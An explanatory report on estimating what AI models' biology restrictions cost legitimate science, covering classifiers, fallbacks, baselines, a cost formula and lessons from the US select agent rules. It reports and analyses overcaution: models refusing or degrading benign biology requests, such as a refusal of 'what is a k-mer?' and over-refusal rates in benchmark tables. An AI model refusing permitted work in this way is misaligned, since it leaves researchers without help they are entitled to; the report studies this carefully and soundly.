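# Measuring the scientific cost of restricting dangerous capabilities in AI models

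## How AI models restrict biology, and who is affected

Developers of large AI models restrict how much their models help with biology because some of that help could contribute to a biological or chemical weapon. These restrictions also block legitimate users, meaning people who want help with lawful research, teaching or medical work and intend no harm. The harm to science depends first on how the restrictions work and whom they block.

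### Why developers restrict biology

Much of biology is dual-use research, meaning its results or methods could serve both beneficial and harmful ends. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives live vaccines as an example. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and advice that helps a vaccine laboratory grow a virus would also help a weapon maker grow it. Similarly, scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure fall sharply.

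Such advice matters more in late 2026 than it used to, because models now often give it well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, reports that Astra scored 55.8% on 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. On the same test, 36 expert virologists had averaged 22.1%. Astra scored 41.4% at repairing errors planted in published laboratory protocols, compared with 54% for a scientist at the 80th percentile of a PhD-level comparison group. Anthropic's product page for *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company's strongest biology model as of November, lists a score of 85.1% for designing new binding proteins in a 24-hour test. An earlier version, Mythos 5, was better than specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a simple virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use viruses of this kind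 for delivery, but Anthropic warned that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Developers infer the danger from tests like these, and they admit that they are quite uncertain. Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for its September models that the models could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. OpenAI "precautionarily" treats Astra as posing a comparable risk, and says that further laboratory studies may change its assessment. When OpenAI activated its biology safeguards for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that they were needed.

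There is little evidence of actual misuse, and it is hard to interpret. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases between December and August in which people used its models in ways that could support weapons development. Two involved gain-of-function research, in which scientists enhance a pathogen to study it. Anthropic took the cases as a sign that state-linked groups doing dual-use research routinely get around its access controls, not as a sign of imminent attack. It also noted that sophisticated actors can hide their motives.

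The restrictions were once narrow. Their stated aim in 2025 was to "narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. A year later, Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow filter, partly because of well-resourced adversaries and because models had become better at real laboratory problems. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, and loosened the block in August.

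### What stands between a request and an answer

In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself on examples until it declines certain requests. OpenAI builds its biology examples from synthetic conversations, real traffic and invented threat scenarios. It keeps this training separate from that of its filters so that the two are less likely to fail on the same request. A scientist whose request is refused sees an ordinary reply that declines to help, though the refusal is sometimes harder to recognise. Since its GPT-5 models of 2025, OpenAI has trained for what it calls safe completions, some of which respond to a question without fully answering it. A virologist may, for example, get a sensible reply that omits the step she asked about.

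Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that flag and block risky requests or answers. Anthropic builds them by writing a long set of rules about which content is in scope, then training the classifier on data produced from those rules. OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to pick out messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then sorts the flagged answers into threat categories and blocks the high-risk ones. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors the main model's internal activity and pauses the answer partway through while a second check runs. It blocks ordinary users from getting help with tasks such as troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment or improving a method for growing a toxin.

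A provider-level block occurs when the provider's filter stops a request before the model can respond. Some studies call this an API refusal, after the interface through which software sends requests to a model. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) identified these blocks by the wording of the stock notice the user receives: OpenAI's mentions "limited access to this content for safety reasons", xAI's reads "Content violates usage guidelines", and Anthropic's system returns only the code "refusal". None of these notices shows the scientist which part of the request triggered the block.

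These blocks appear to account for most of the restrictions scientists encounter. Wintermute and colleagues gave AI agents 61 tasks adapted from published biology. With GPT-5.5, the provider's filter stopped 40% of them and the model itself declined 4%, although it could decline only requests that got past the filter. Agents also carry out tasks with many steps, and a block at any step can make the whole task fail.

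The filters seem to respond largely to surface wording. One of the 61 tasks is a request for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which a laboratory developing antivenom might need. Another task, from a set with concealed hazards, is a request for a recipe to produce and purify "the protein in the FASTA file", a plain sequence file. That protein is a toxin, but the request doesn't use the word, and only someone who analysed the sequence would find out.

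Some providers pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Fable 5 first fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 and later to Opus 5. The scientist sees a notice of the switch and gets the weaker model's answer. Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 wherever its classifiers triggered. The loss in answer quality may be small for a routine question and large for a hard one.

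Account-level rules depend on who is asking. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross a risk threshold, sometimes by hand. It may then suspend the account, invite the user to apply for special access, or move the account to a stricter setting in which the model refuses a wider range of dual-use questions. A researcher moved to the stricter setting could be refused an answer to a question the model answered before. Account-level rules can also give scientists more access. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and Anthropic gives the version with fewer restrictions to people and organisations it has vetted.

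The remaining measure is to leave data on harmful agents out of the training set, so that the model never learns the material. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) cautions that this may weaken a model for beneficial uses such as vaccine design. The scientist gets a poorer answer that looks like an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge, with no notice of the restriction, so this loss to research is the hardest to measure. The developer also cannot restore the missing knowledge for a trusted user by switching off a filter.

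### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous request that it lets through. Researchers call a high rate of false positives over-refusal. A typical classifier scores how risky each request looks, and the provider sets a threshold above which the system blocks requests. Dangerous and harmless requests often look alike, so their scores overlap and no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

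Anthropic deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign, so some of its false positives are a policy choice. It also counts a false positive only when the classifier flags content outside its intended scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so Anthropic counts a block on a virologist's lawful question as correct, although anyone estimating the effect on science has to count it as a loss. A developer's published false-positive rate will therefore understate the burden on working biologists.

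SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's two most recent flagship models as of September 2026 on *BioTIER* (2026), which mixes requests a model should refuse with benign ones. The results show a trade-off between refusing dangerous requests and answering benign ones.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of requests marked for refusal | 66.2% | 82.9% |
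| Allowed, of benign requests | 99% | 95.3% |

Astra's safeguards block 16.7 percentage points more of the requests they should block and 3.7 points more of those they should allow. The practical effect depends on the mix of traffic. If B is the number of benign requests and D the number of dangerous ones, the safeguards block (0.037 × B) / (0.167 × D), or about 0.22 × B/D, extra benign requests for each extra dangerous one. If, for illustration, a thousand benign biology requests arrived for every dangerous one, the safeguards would block about 220 more benign requests for each additional dangerous one. At ten thousand to one, they would block about 2,200. Nobody outside the companies knows the true ratio, and test questions are a poor stand-in for real traffic, but dangerous requests are surely rare, so a few points of over-refusal can frustrate a large number of scientists.

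OpenAI's own test of the model without its filters is consistent with this. The newer model handled 99.8% of severe requests safely, up from 94.3% for the earlier one, but it answered 97.8% of benign biology requests without over-refusing, down from 98.9%. OpenAI's launch summary advertised fewer unnecessary refusals, which may be true across all subjects combined, but in biology they increased.

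Besides moving the threshold, a developer can make the classifier better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, which can reduce both kinds of error at once. Anthropic says it did this in its August update by rewriting the rules to exempt benign uses in detail, retraining the classifier, and checking that it still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research. The distinction matters when someone credits a policy change with helping science, because raising the threshold allows more useful work but adds some risk, while improving the classifier need not add any.

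### Who is affected

Virologists, toxicologists and protein designers work closest to the restricted subjects. After the August update, Anthropic still listed virology, toxicology and molecular design among the subjects on which Fable falls back to a weaker model, and it acknowledged that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Fable 5.2 keeps strong biology safeguards, and biomedical organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. These scientists' papers also routinely use words such as "pathogen" and "immune evasion", which are the most likely to set off a filter.

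Public health staff and vaccine developers work close to restricted topics whenever an outbreak involves a pathogen that a developer has listed as dangerous. Jason McLellan, whose work on coronavirus proteins contributed to the main COVID-19 vaccines, described one such case to the National Academies committee. Expert vaccine researchers wanted to use AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, to design an mpox vaccine. Its developers had planned to prevent users from designing certain viral sequences, so the researchers could not use it at first. They received access after several weeks, a normally modest delay that would be serious in an epidemic.

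Clinicians and students usually work further from the restricted topics. Most of their questions concern symptoms, laboratory results or textbook biology, the kinds of request that Anthropic set out to stop restricting in August. They still encounter false positives, but a student who gets a weaker model's explanation of how a virus enters a cell has probably lost very little.

For small firms, the difficulty is less the subject they study than getting an exemption from the restrictions. OpenAI acknowledges on its help page for the *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The programme is reserved for select institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and applicants go through their account representative. A three-person biotech company may be doing the same virology as a large drug maker but have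 no representative to ask.

The same problem is probably worse for researchers outside rich countries, though the evidence is indirect. Vetting favours institutions that already have biosafety and security controls and that a US provider can easily check. National policy can also restrict access. After the US government lifted export controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic announced that it had restored access for a set of US organisations.

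## Defining the cost and the baseline

The cost of a restriction is the gap between what scientists achieve under it and what they would have achieved without it. Nobody can observe the alternative, so analysts have to specify it, and reasonable specifications give very different answers. *Setting the Foundation* (2024), a chapter of the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, advises analysts to identify such questions early because they can have "a profound impact on analytic outcomes". Analysts who settle them after seeing the data may also come to favour whichever choice gives the result they expected.

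### Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the restriction. OIRA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a primer from the White House office that reviews federal regulations, defines it as an agency's best assessment of "what the world would be like absent the action". For an AI model, that means the same model with no biology restriction. People also use two other baselines, often without saying so. One is last year's model, which the scientist was using before, and the other is the best alternative model she could use.

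Suppose a scientist needs ten hours to troubleshoot a failed experiment by hand, six with last year's model, and two with the newest model. The newest model refuses to help, so she uses a rival model instead and finishes in three and a half hours, including the time it takes to switch.

| Comparison | Hours | Effect of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Newest model unrestricted, against no AI help | 2 and 10 | 8 hours lost |
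| Newest model unrestricted, against the best model she can reach | 2 and 3.5 | 1.5 hours lost |
| Last year's model, against the best model she can reach | 6 and 3.5 | 2.5 hours gained |

The eight-hour figure is right only for someone with no alternative, such as a scientist whose employer permits a single provider. The apparent gain of 2.5 hours measures how much better off scientists are than a year ago, so using it would credit the restriction with progress that would have happened anyway. For most purposes the estimate should be 1.5 hours, which compares the baseline of using the unrestricted model with what the scientist does under the restriction, including using the rival model.

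However, an unrestricted model may never have been an option. Anthropic says that if it had not launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, it would have held the model back for weeks or months. Against that baseline, the block took nothing from biologists at first, because they would not have had Fable 5 anyway. This argument weakens over time, because Anthropic would eventually have released the delayed model with better filters. It also relies on Anthropic's own account of what it would have done, and a developer has an interest in choosing a baseline that makes its restriction look less harmful.

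Regulators face the same temptation. Dale Whittington, commenting on a draft revision of the US government's guidance on regulatory analysis, argued that analyses should routinely use several baselines, to limit the bias from strategically selecting one. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the White House budget office rescinded the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, which the OIRA primer summarises. Whittington's advice still suits AI restrictions well, because reporting two or three baselines takes little extra work and shows readers how much the results depend on the choice.

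When a policy changes an existing restriction, OIRA generally recommends a baseline in which the old rule stays in force. Anthropic's August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% compared with such a baseline, the near-total block at launch. That figure doesn't measure how much the remaining restrictions hinder professional biologists, whose requests still fall back.

The baseline also changes as other models improve. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the time until each group obtains an adequate substitute for a withheld AI model. At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.70 a year for legitimate defenders, the average wait is 1/0.70, or about 1.4 years. About half of them would still lack a substitute after one year, and about a quarter after two (e^(−0.70t) after t years). The rate is an assumption, and Commey's model treats a substitute as either adequate or not. Even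 so, an estimate of scientific cost has to state the period it covers, because a restriction may hinder research much more in its first months than after rival models catch up.

A comparison of the cost of a restriction with the reduction in risk should use the same baseline for both. OpenAI's 2025 threshold for dangerous biology capability, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, concerns how much a model helps novices relative to "tools available in 2021". Combining that with a scientist's loss relative to the best models of 2026 would assume that scientists have several other modern models to turn to but attackers have none. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) calculate the harm added by AI by multiplying the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracting the harm expected without AI. A restriction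 prevents less than that added harm wherever an attacker could turn to another model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues also found the evidence on biological risk too thin to support a usable number.

Reporting the cost on its own is safer than reporting it as part of a ratio. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of how attaching an image changes what models refuse, calculated how many times worse a harmful answer would have to be than a false refusal to justify the extra refusals. The result varied by a factor of 2.4 across three models, but by a factor of 100 depending on the assumed share of harmful requests, which the study did not measure.

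### Kinds of cost

The most visible cost is a task that the scientist gives up. She may also finish the task but do it worse because a fallback model gave her a poorer answer. Some of the cost is time spent rephrasing a question or moving the work to another model. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) reports that some Fable 5 users had sessions stop mid-task. A scientist in that position may have to rebuild the context elsewhere to continue.

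Delay is harder to account for, because scientists may do other useful work while they wait. The closest precedent is a 2018 study of US biosecurity policy by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues. *Opportunity Cost Analysis Framework* separates active time, which people spend on compliance, from passive time, which they spend waiting for a review or approval. Every hour of active time is lost to research, but a week of passive time might take away almost no research time or make a scientist miss a whole field season.

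These small losses can lead to larger ones. Berger and colleagues describe a threshold of burden below which people work more slowly and above which they stop doing the regulated work. The threshold differs between people and institutions. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), the same team spoke to people affected by US rules on dangerous pathogens. Slow reviews could lead researchers to switch to unregulated topics, and frustration contributed to some decisions to leave the field. Institutions cut back training places and visiting-scientist programmes. The team spoke to too few people to say how common these responses were, but it is reasonable to look for milder versions of them under AI restrictions. A blocked prompt is a much smaller burden than a security check, though it may recur many times a day.

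Unequal access is a distributional effect, which OIRA asks agencies to describe separately because a total can hide it. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, the extra false refusals fell on harmless questions about subjects such as self-harm and violence, which are close to what a model should refuse. In biology, virologists and toxicologists would ask the equivalent questions, so their loss could be severe even if the average loss across all scientists is small.

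### Private cost, social cost and rare large losses

The private cost of a restriction falls on the user, as lost hours, a weaker paper or a missed grant deadline. The social cost is what everyone loses, including other scientists who would have built on the work and patients who would have benefited from it. The social cost is often larger, since a scientist captures little of the value of a discovery, but it can also be smaller. If a rival publishes the same result a month after a blocked team would have, the team loses a great deal, but the result reaches everyone else only about a month late.

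A developer's lost business is mostly not a cost to science. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). When users switch, a competitor gains the revenue Anthropic loses. OIRA treats a shift in sales from one business to another as a distributional effect, so the estimate should include only the users' trouble in switching and any drop in the quality of their work.

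US law already recognises that restricting pathogens can harm research. When the government decides whether to put an animal or plant pathogen on the select agent list, which brings registration and personnel checks, it must consider the effect on research into solutions for the disease. According to the Federal Register, a 2018 law added this requirement, including whether the harm to research would "substantially outweigh" the risk of leaving the agent off the list. The National Academies were similarly concerned that select agent rules may impede research that could protect against biological threats.

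Losses of that kind are rare but can be very large, so an average is misleading. Suppose one blocked task in a million delays a vaccine or drug, and each such delay costs society $1 billion. The expected loss is then $1,000 per blocked task, which could easily exceed the value of the hours lost on a typical one. A survey of 500 blocked tasks would almost certainly include no such case and would miss this part of the cost. Estimates should therefore report the typical loss and the rare large loss separately, with a range for the probability of the large loss.

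### The formula

The yearly cost of a restriction, C, is:

C = N × T × b × [(1 − w) × v + w × s] + A + D

| Term | Meaning | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of legitimate users | Partly observed: providers can count accounts but not intentions |
| T | AI-assisted tasks per user per year | Observed, from provider logs or user surveys |
| b | Share of those tasks that the restriction blocks | Observed by providers; outsiders have to approximate it |
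| w | Share of blocked tasks with an adequate substitute | Partly observed, by following what users do next |
| v | Average loss from a blocked task without an adequate substitute | Inferred |
| s | Average cost of switching to a substitute | Observed, if users record their time |
| A | Total yearly cost of applying for access | Mostly observed, as staff hours and waiting time |
| D | Yearly value of work never attempted | Inferred |

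N × T × b is the number of tasks blocked in a year. The expression in square brackets is the average loss per blocked task. For a share w of these tasks, the loss is only s, the trouble of switching, and for the rest it is v. The terms v, s, A and D must all be in the same unit, either hours or money. OIRA advises agencies to show physical units alongside money, which here lets readers check the number of hours before arguing about what an hour is worth.

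The unrestricted model is the baseline for b and v, and w and s account for the user's alternatives. Measuring v against the best model the user can still reach, and then multiplying by (1 − w), counts the same workaround twice and understates the cost.

T counts tasks, not messages. A scientist who rephrases one question five times and gets five refusals has one blocked task, and the rephrasing belongs in s if she then finds a substitute, or in v if she doesn't. The blocked share, b, should include fallbacks to a weaker model as well as outright refusals, and b can change from week to week. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes one Claude Opus release that refused "what is a *k*-mer?", a basic question about short stretches of sequence, in the same week that it freely discussed the genomics of dangerous viruses.

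Dividing tasks into those with and without an adequate substitute is a simplification, as it is in Commey's model. If a fallback model delivers 70% of the value of the unrestricted one, the estimator can treat the task as having no adequate substitute and set v at the missing 30%, but should apply the same standard of adequacy throughout. The formula also multiplies averages, which gives inaccurate results when the people who use AI most for biology are also the people the filters block most. Calculating the first part separately for virologists, clinicians, students and other groups, then adding up the results, is more accurate and also shows how unequal the burden is.

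Little existing research helps with v. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic study of competition between AI providers, reports that benchmarks for productivity lost to degraded AI service were still underdeveloped in April 2026. A can also be very uncertain, even though it looks like simple bookkeeping. When the US government published a draft of its select agent rule, Brickley, in *Sweeping controls on select agents*, reported first-year costs from $23,400 to $730,400 for each of more than 1,500 institutions. The total would have been about $35 million if every institution had been at the bottom of that range, and about $1.1 billion if every one had been at the top.

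### Common errors

The scientific cost depends as much on what a scientist does after a refusal as on b. Wintermute and colleagues write that the refusal rates they recorded on routine biology tasks show "a real cost to legitimate research". That is plausible, but those rates correspond only to b. Bede.im describes a case where the loss was probably small. A molecular biologist asked several models to research a chemical method for removing human DNA from patient samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the others answered, in 3 to 27 minutes. The biologist scored the two best answers, which came from two open-weight models, at 85%, and the older Claude Opus 5's answer at 75%. One of the two best answers cost five cents. A scientist who already had the other models set up would have lost only minutes to the refusal, but this was one question with one judge, and nobody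 knows how well Opus 5.5 would have done without the block.

Refusal counts can also be too low, because they miss vague answers and gaps in a model's training and count a whole failed agent task as a single refusal.

Another error is to count one delay more than once. Suppose a laboratory waits three weeks for approval to use a less restricted model. An estimator might enter the wait under A, count every task blocked during those weeks in the first part of the formula, and add the project's late start under D, though all three may describe the same loss. One solution is to include only the hours spent on the application in A, and to count the effects of waiting where they appear in the work. Salaries can also be counted twice, because the value of a delayed result already includes the value of the labour that would have produced it.

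As a measure of what science has lost, published papers are easy to count but leave out much of the work at stake. Berger and colleagues list public health laboratories, veterinary diagnostic laboratories and companies developing treatments among the institutions affected by biosecurity policy, and papers are not the main product of any of these. In a simple count, a routine paper also counts as much as one that leads to a vaccine. Losses take time to appear, since experiments that a block prevented in mid-2026 might have produced papers in 2027 or 2028. AI also makes papers easier to write, so the count could rise even if researchers are not learning more.

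Paper counts can also mislead when researchers redirect their work. A virologist who moves from a restricted pathogen to an unrestricted one may publish as much as before, so her total output shows no loss even if knowledge of the dangerous pathogen suffers. Counting only papers on the restricted pathogen overstates the loss, because it treats her new work as worthless. Paper counts are most useful as a sign that activity in a field has changed, alongside evidence on who left and what they did instead. They are not a value to put into the formula, and adding the value of lost papers to the value of the hours that would have produced them would again count the same loss twice.

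Leaving out D because it produces no log entries is probably the most serious error. Berger and colleagues warn that adding up only the direct costs of a policy underestimates its consequences, and they found little or no quantitative data on the indirect costs. If a restriction is strict enough that virologists stop using a model for their work, N and T fall, fewer blocked tasks appear in the logs, and the cost measured without D falls while the true cost rises.

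When D is too uncertain to estimate, OIRA's primer suggests a break-even calculation, which finds how large D would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that a programme giving vetted scientists fuller access would cost $3 million a year and save $2 million a year in measured losses. Ignoring any added risk, the programme is worthwhile if it also enables work worth at least $1 million a year that nobody would otherwise have attempted. Experts who cannot estimate D may still be able to judge whether it is likely to exceed that amount.

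## Reading the evidence from the US select agent rules

The best-known measurement of how restricting dangerous biology affected research concerns the US select agent rules, which control who may hold the pathogens and toxins on a government list. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that the cost of producing a paper on two of these pathogens had risen two- to five-fold after Congress tightened the rules. Much of that rise could come from the government's large increase in funding for the same research at about the same time, so it would be risky to apply the figure to AI.

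### What the laws required

Until 2001, federal rules mainly covered transfers of listed agents between laboratories. When someone mailed anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists that autumn, officials did not know how many laboratories held the bacterium or how many people had access to it, according to Gronvall's *Improving the Select Agent Program* (2008). Congress responded by passing two laws.

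The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred "restricted persons" from possessing select agents, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). Restricted persons included convicted felons, users of illegal drugs, people with a dishonourable discharge from the military, and nationals of countries that the US designates as supporters of terrorism. The Act also made it a crime to possess an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research or another peaceful purpose.

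The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of June 2002 dealt mostly with laboratories. Any institution holding a listed agent had to register, write security and safety plans, and accept inspections. Everyone with access needed approval from the Attorney General after an FBI background check. The regulations that followed, interim in 2003 and final in 2005, also required laboratories to keep an up-to-date inventory of their agents and retain the records for three years. Perkel reported in *'Select agent' clearances delayed* that federal agencies had completed only about half of the inspections weeks before the first deadline for full compliance.

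### What the Carnegie Mellon study found

Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman compared research on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus published before and after the two laws. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent, as a control. They counted papers and authors, tracked how many authors entered and left each field, and mapped which organisations and countries published together. They also divided the number of papers by the US research money awarded.

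Most of these measures suggested a growing field. After 2002, more papers appeared each year, more people wrote them, and new authors entered the field faster. More organisations joined the research networks for both pathogens. According to the university's 2010 announcement of the results, published by CMU Portugal, there was also no mass exodus of US scientists, and no small group of "gatekeeper" institutions had come to control the work.

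The study's results on foreign collaboration were mixed. Co-authorship between US and foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. This decline is surprising because the rules mainly govern possession of dangerous agents, so the cause may have been a more general wariness about the subject. Press coverage simplified the results. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reported that US laboratories working on anthrax or Ebola were collaborating less with foreign ones.

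Dias and colleagues identified two harms. Authors left and joined select agent research at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The number of papers per million dollars also fell sharply.

| | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper | Rise relative to *Klebsiella* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
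| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

The "two- to five-fold" headline comes from the first two rows. Accounts of the study often leave out the decline in the third row. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, a Scientific American podcast, said that the figures for the comparison bacterium "stayed the same", but in the study they fell from 26 to 17. Papers on an unrestricted bacterium therefore also became about 50% more expensive, for reasons unrelated to the select agent rules. The last column divides the other two increases by this one, which lowers the range to between 1.5-fold and 3.7-fold. These figures are approximate because the inputs are rounded to whole papers.

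### How much of the rise could come from the funding surge

The comparison with *Klebsiella* removes trends that affected all microbiology, but it can't remove the effect of the surge in biodefence money, because that money was not aimed at *Klebsiella* research. The main funder, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), increased its biodefence research budget from $200 million in 2001 to an average of $1.6 billion a year from 2004, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Most of the increase came in one year. The Scientist's *Bioterrorism Research* put the budget at $270 million for the 2002 fiscal year and at least $1.5 billion for 2003.

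Papers per dollar fall whenever funding grows faster than the number of papers. Suppose a field receives $10 million a year and publishes 170 papers, or 17 per million dollars. If funding then rises tenfold to $100 million and papers double to 340, the field publishes 3.4 papers per million dollars. This is a five-fold fall, very close to the anthrax result, even though no rule slowed the research. The study's ratio alone is not enough to distinguish this case from one in which the money went to paperwork.

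The number of papers is likely to grow more slowly than funding. The first money in a field usually goes to experienced teams with equipment and samples, and later money has to pay for newcomers to learn the work. NIAID's new regional biodefence centres involved nearly 500 lead scientists, and the National Research Council notes that most were new to biodefence. The country also had to build more laboratories. It had five that could handle the most dangerous pathogens before the 2001 attacks, and by 2009 it had 15 or more in operation or under development. Any start-up spending of this kind in the funding totals could not have produced papers for years.

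Publication delay has a similar effect. Suppose that each million dollars always yields 17 papers three years after the award, and that funding jumps from $10 million to $80 million a year. For the first three years the field still publishes only 170 papers a year, or about two per million dollars of current funding. Over the first six years the average is 9.6 per million, a fall of more than 40% from 17, even though the research is just as productive as before.

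The starting figure of 17 papers per million grant dollars is suspiciously high. It implies that an anthrax paper cost about $59,000 in grants before 2002, which is very little for laboratory work on a lethal bacterium. Other money that the calculation leaves out, such as university salaries or army budgets, probably paid for much of the early research. If new grants later covered those costs, papers per grant dollar would fall even if the total cost of the work stayed the same.

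The difference between the two pathogens also suggests that funding contributed to the rise in cost per paper. Anthrax and Ebola came under the same laws, yet the cost of an anthrax paper rose about 2.4 times as much. If the rules raised costs equally for both, they can't explain more than the 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. The rest of the anthrax rise is most likely due to new grants, since anthrax was the weapon in the attacks and an obvious priority for funding. However, the rules may have added less to the costs of Ebola laboratories, which already had tight security before 2001.

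*Klebsiella* may not be a clean comparison either. In 2005, more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter arguing that biodefence had diverted resources from other research. NIAID disagreed, replying in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) that its parent agency would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 without the biodefence money. If the microbiologists were right, the surge in biodefence funding also affected research on ordinary bacteria, which distorts the comparison in a direction that is hard to predict.

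The rules may still have harmed anthrax research, but the five-fold figure is an upper limit on their effect only if the funding surge had no effect, which is very unlikely. Berger and colleagues found that most published work on the select agent rules also failed to separate the rules' effects from swings in funding.

### Evidence from laboratories

Scientists' accounts of how they spent their time avoid the funding problem, but they come from small and possibly unrepresentative groups. Some researchers told Casman that paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money went to cameras, guards and walls. One select agent researcher told Berger and colleagues that administration took as much as 20–25% of his time. If that is typical, the same experiments need 25–33% more staff time (1/0.80 and 1/0.75), which is below the 1.5-fold limit from the Ebola figures. A doubling would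 exceed that limit, but it may describe the worst-affected projects.

Waiting times for personnel clearance are better documented. The FBI check took one to a few months for US citizens and could take much longer for foreign nationals, whose records are harder to obtain. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they could not afford to pay them while they waited. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, told Grant that it took her about a month to get into the highest-containment laboratory in 1998, but that by 2010 a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the lower-level laboratory used for training. The Army adds its own medical and psychological tests and other requirements, so the laws account for only part of that increase. New staff often train on harmless material while they wait, so not all of the time is lost, but the wait still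 uses up part of any grant with a fixed end date.

Some of the rules' costs appear directly in institutions' budgets. Background and suitability checks for people working with the most dangerous agents could cost more than $2,000 each. After a 2017 rule required laboratories to prove that killed samples were dead, they spent from about $100,000 to several million dollars testing their methods, and the money came out of research grants. Nearly a year after the rule took effect, several virus laboratories still had no approved method, so they could not take killed samples out of containment for further experiments.

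Evidence on people leaving the field is mixed. Dias and colleagues found higher turnover of authors, which could mean that frustrated experts left, or that newcomers came for the funding and moved on after a few years. A later episode is easier to interpret because only one agent changed status, on a known date, without a funding surge like that of 2003. When the government added the SARS coronavirus to the list in 2012, many researchers closed their SARS programmes and moved to unlisted pathogens. Berger and colleagues don't say how many researchers left, and nobody can know what they would have discovered. But a close relative of the virus caused the COVID-19 pandemic less than eight years later, so this may be an example of the rare, large losses that an average hides.

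Whole institutions also gave up their registration, 27 in 2015 and 16 in 2016, when about 280 remained. Some had changed their research focus or moved the work elsewhere, so the rules were not the only reason. Universities that hired few or no select agent researchers kept hiring people to study tuberculosis, which needs similar containment but is not on the list. This suggests that the rules deterred these universities, rather than the general difficulty of working with dangerous microbes.

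Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale surveyed microbiologists and documented 13 episodes in which laboratories had destroyed viruses, bacteria or fungi, according to KUNC's *Curbs on Pathogens Pose Dilemma for Scientists* (2011). Anne Vidaver, a plant pathologist in Nebraska, had spent a few years studying a bacterium that makes grass poisonous to sheep when the government added it to the select agent list. She could not fund the new security measures, so she destroyed her cultures. A government laboratory held duplicates, but she knew of colleagues who had destroyed unique samples. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention replied that it helps scientists transfer samples to registered laboratories and often pays for shipping. Casadevall answered that busy doctors and researchers lack time for the paperwork, and that destroying samples is the easiest way to comply.

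Thirteen is a minimum, and Imperiale said that the survey could not show what share of strains had been lost. The value of the losses is even harder to estimate. Most old samples are never needed again, but stored influenza strains helped researchers understand the 2009 pandemic virus. Counts of published papers would not reflect such a loss until someone needed the missing strain. The Scientist's *Select Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research* describes hospital laboratories that destroyed patients' samples of the fungus that causes Valley fever, a lung disease, instead of sending them to the Arizona researcher who was studying an epidemic of it.

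Fear of prosecution probably contributed. *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, in Popular Science, reports that prosecutors charged a University of Connecticut student with "unjustified possession of a select agent" for keeping anthrax-infected tissue in his reference collection. His dean said that graduate students learn to keep specimens. *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (Sutton, 2009) asked 509 federally funded biodefence researchers how worried they were about breaking the rules by accident, on a scale of 1 to 5. Of the 198 who replied, 64% chose 3 or higher, which Sutton calls a high level of anxiety, although that figure includes everyone who chose the midpoint. Even so, 93.4% thought that the government should regulate select agents.

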